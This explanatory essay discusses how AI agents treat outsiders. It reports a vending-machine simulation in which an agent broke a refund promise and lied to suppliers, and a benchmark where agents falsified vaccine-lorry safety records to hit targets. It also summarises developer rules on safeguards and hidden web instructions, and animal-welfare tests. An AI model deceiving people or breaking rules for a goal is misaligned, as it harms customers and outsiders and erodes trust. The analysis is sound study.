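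An agent can harm people by breaking its word as well as by negotiating skilfully. In February 2026, Andon Labs, which tests AI agents in simulated businesses, reported on a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 ran a vending machine business for a simulated year. Andon Labs had told the model to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance. When a customer asked for a refund on an expired chocolate bar, the model promised one but then decided not to send it, reasoning that every dollar counted. It also lied to suppliers. The instruction was extreme and the customer was simulated, but many real companies tell their agents to maximise something, and a customer owed $3.50 is unlikely to pursue it.

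### Developers' written rules on third parties

Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. It uses "principals" for those whose instructions Claude acts on: Anthropic, the businesses that build products with Claude, and the users of those products. The other party in a negotiation is a non-principal. Claude should be honest and considerate towards that person but not represent their interests.

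Under this rule, an agent acting for a homeowner may not invent a rival quote to lower a plumber's price. It may still bargain hard, so a plumber without an agent could end up with less even if the homeowner's agent follows the rule.

The constitution treats other AI agents differently from people. Claude should be courteous to agents that are courteous too, can be suspicious of hostile ones, and need not follow any agent's instructions. Courtesy to an agent therefore depends partly on reciprocity, but Claude should be considerate to people, such as a child or a confused customer, even if they offer nothing in return.

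Another passage of the constitution applies directly to the Medicare case. It says that Claude will meet obstacles during long tasks, including refusals of permission, and should be wary of concluding that a safeguard doesn't apply. It is better for Claude to report that it can't complete the task than to get around the safeguard.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (29 October 2026) organises it around faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness comes first, and it means that a model should serve what people value, within OpenAI's limits and under human oversight. People's instructions are normally the best evidence of what they value.

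An instruction shows only what the person giving it wants, which is a problem for outsiders. A researcher's request for spending figures is no evidence of what Services Australia permits, so the agency's protection has to come from OpenAI's limits or from the values of harm minimization, honesty and care. The September 2025 version of the Model Spec had a more specific rule that kept an agent within an agreed scope, including which systems it could access and what side effects it could cause. But the agent and its user agree on that scope without the system's owner.

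Anthropic's constitution and the 2025 Model Spec also have the model treat text it finds on a web page as information rather than orders. This is a sensible defence against attackers who hide instructions there, such as an instruction to forward the user's emails. But an honest notice that automated bookings are forbidden reaches the agent in the same way. An agent that dismissed both messages as untrusted text would be safer for its user but worse for everyone else. Applied properly, the rules mean that the agent doesn't have to obey the notice but should take into account that the owner objects.

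Anthropic's wording on animals is more explicit than OpenAI's. Under its constitution, Claude should weigh the welfare of non-human beings whose interests matter morally. The constitution does not settle which beings those are or how much they count, so it probably covers a hedgehog but may not cover a beetle. Two of OpenAI's five headings contain the word "human" and none mentions animals, although harm minimization and care could both include them. A model's behavior also depends on its training, and only tests can show whether the difference in wording matters.

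### Tests with animals and absent people

In *What do Large Language Models Say About Animals?*, Kanepajs, Basu and colleagues (2025) built AnimalHarmBench, a test with 1,850 questions based on Reddit post titles and 2,500 artificial ones that combined 50 kinds of animal with 50 situations. Other language models judged whether each answer made harm to animals more or less likely. The results differed noticeably between models and between kinds of animal. Using models as judges makes such a large test practical, but a judge that has the same blind spot as the model it is scoring will miss the problem.

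*Speciesism in AI* (Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 1,003 items about treating animals worse because of their species. The models were good at recognising speciesist statements but rarely condemned them. When forced to choose, they saved one person over several animals more often than human participants did. In free writing, they often treated harm to farm animals as normal but refused to help with similar harm to other animals. People are similarly inconsistent when they protect hedgehogs and ignore toads, and the models presumably learned this from human writing.

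Both studies mainly measured what models write, and a model's actions can be quite different. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li et al., 2025) gave 12 models 40 workplace tasks, each with a performance target that the agent could reach by breaking a rule. In one task, an agent managing lorries that carry vaccines could meet its delivery target by falsifying safety records. The people at risk, such as the drivers and other road users, were not in the conversation.

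The twelve models broke the rules in between 1.3% and 71.4% of cases, and nine of them did so in 30–50%. When the researchers asked models to judge their own actions, the models often recognised those actions as unethical. A developer that only asked its model whether falsifying safety records is wrong would have got a reassuring answer. These models are about a year old, and newer ones may do better, but the gap between judgement and behaviour is a good reason to test agents on tasks.

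A more direct test of how agents treat outsiders would run each task twice, changing only whether the affected party can object. For example, an agent running a shop might owe refunds to 100 customers who will complain if it doesn't pay, and to another 100 who have moved away and left only their bank details. If it pays 95 of the first group and 60 of the second, the difference of 35 refunds is due to whether the customers could complain. The same test could compare how an agent treats a website whose owner reads the access logs with how it treats an identical one that nobody has maintained for years.
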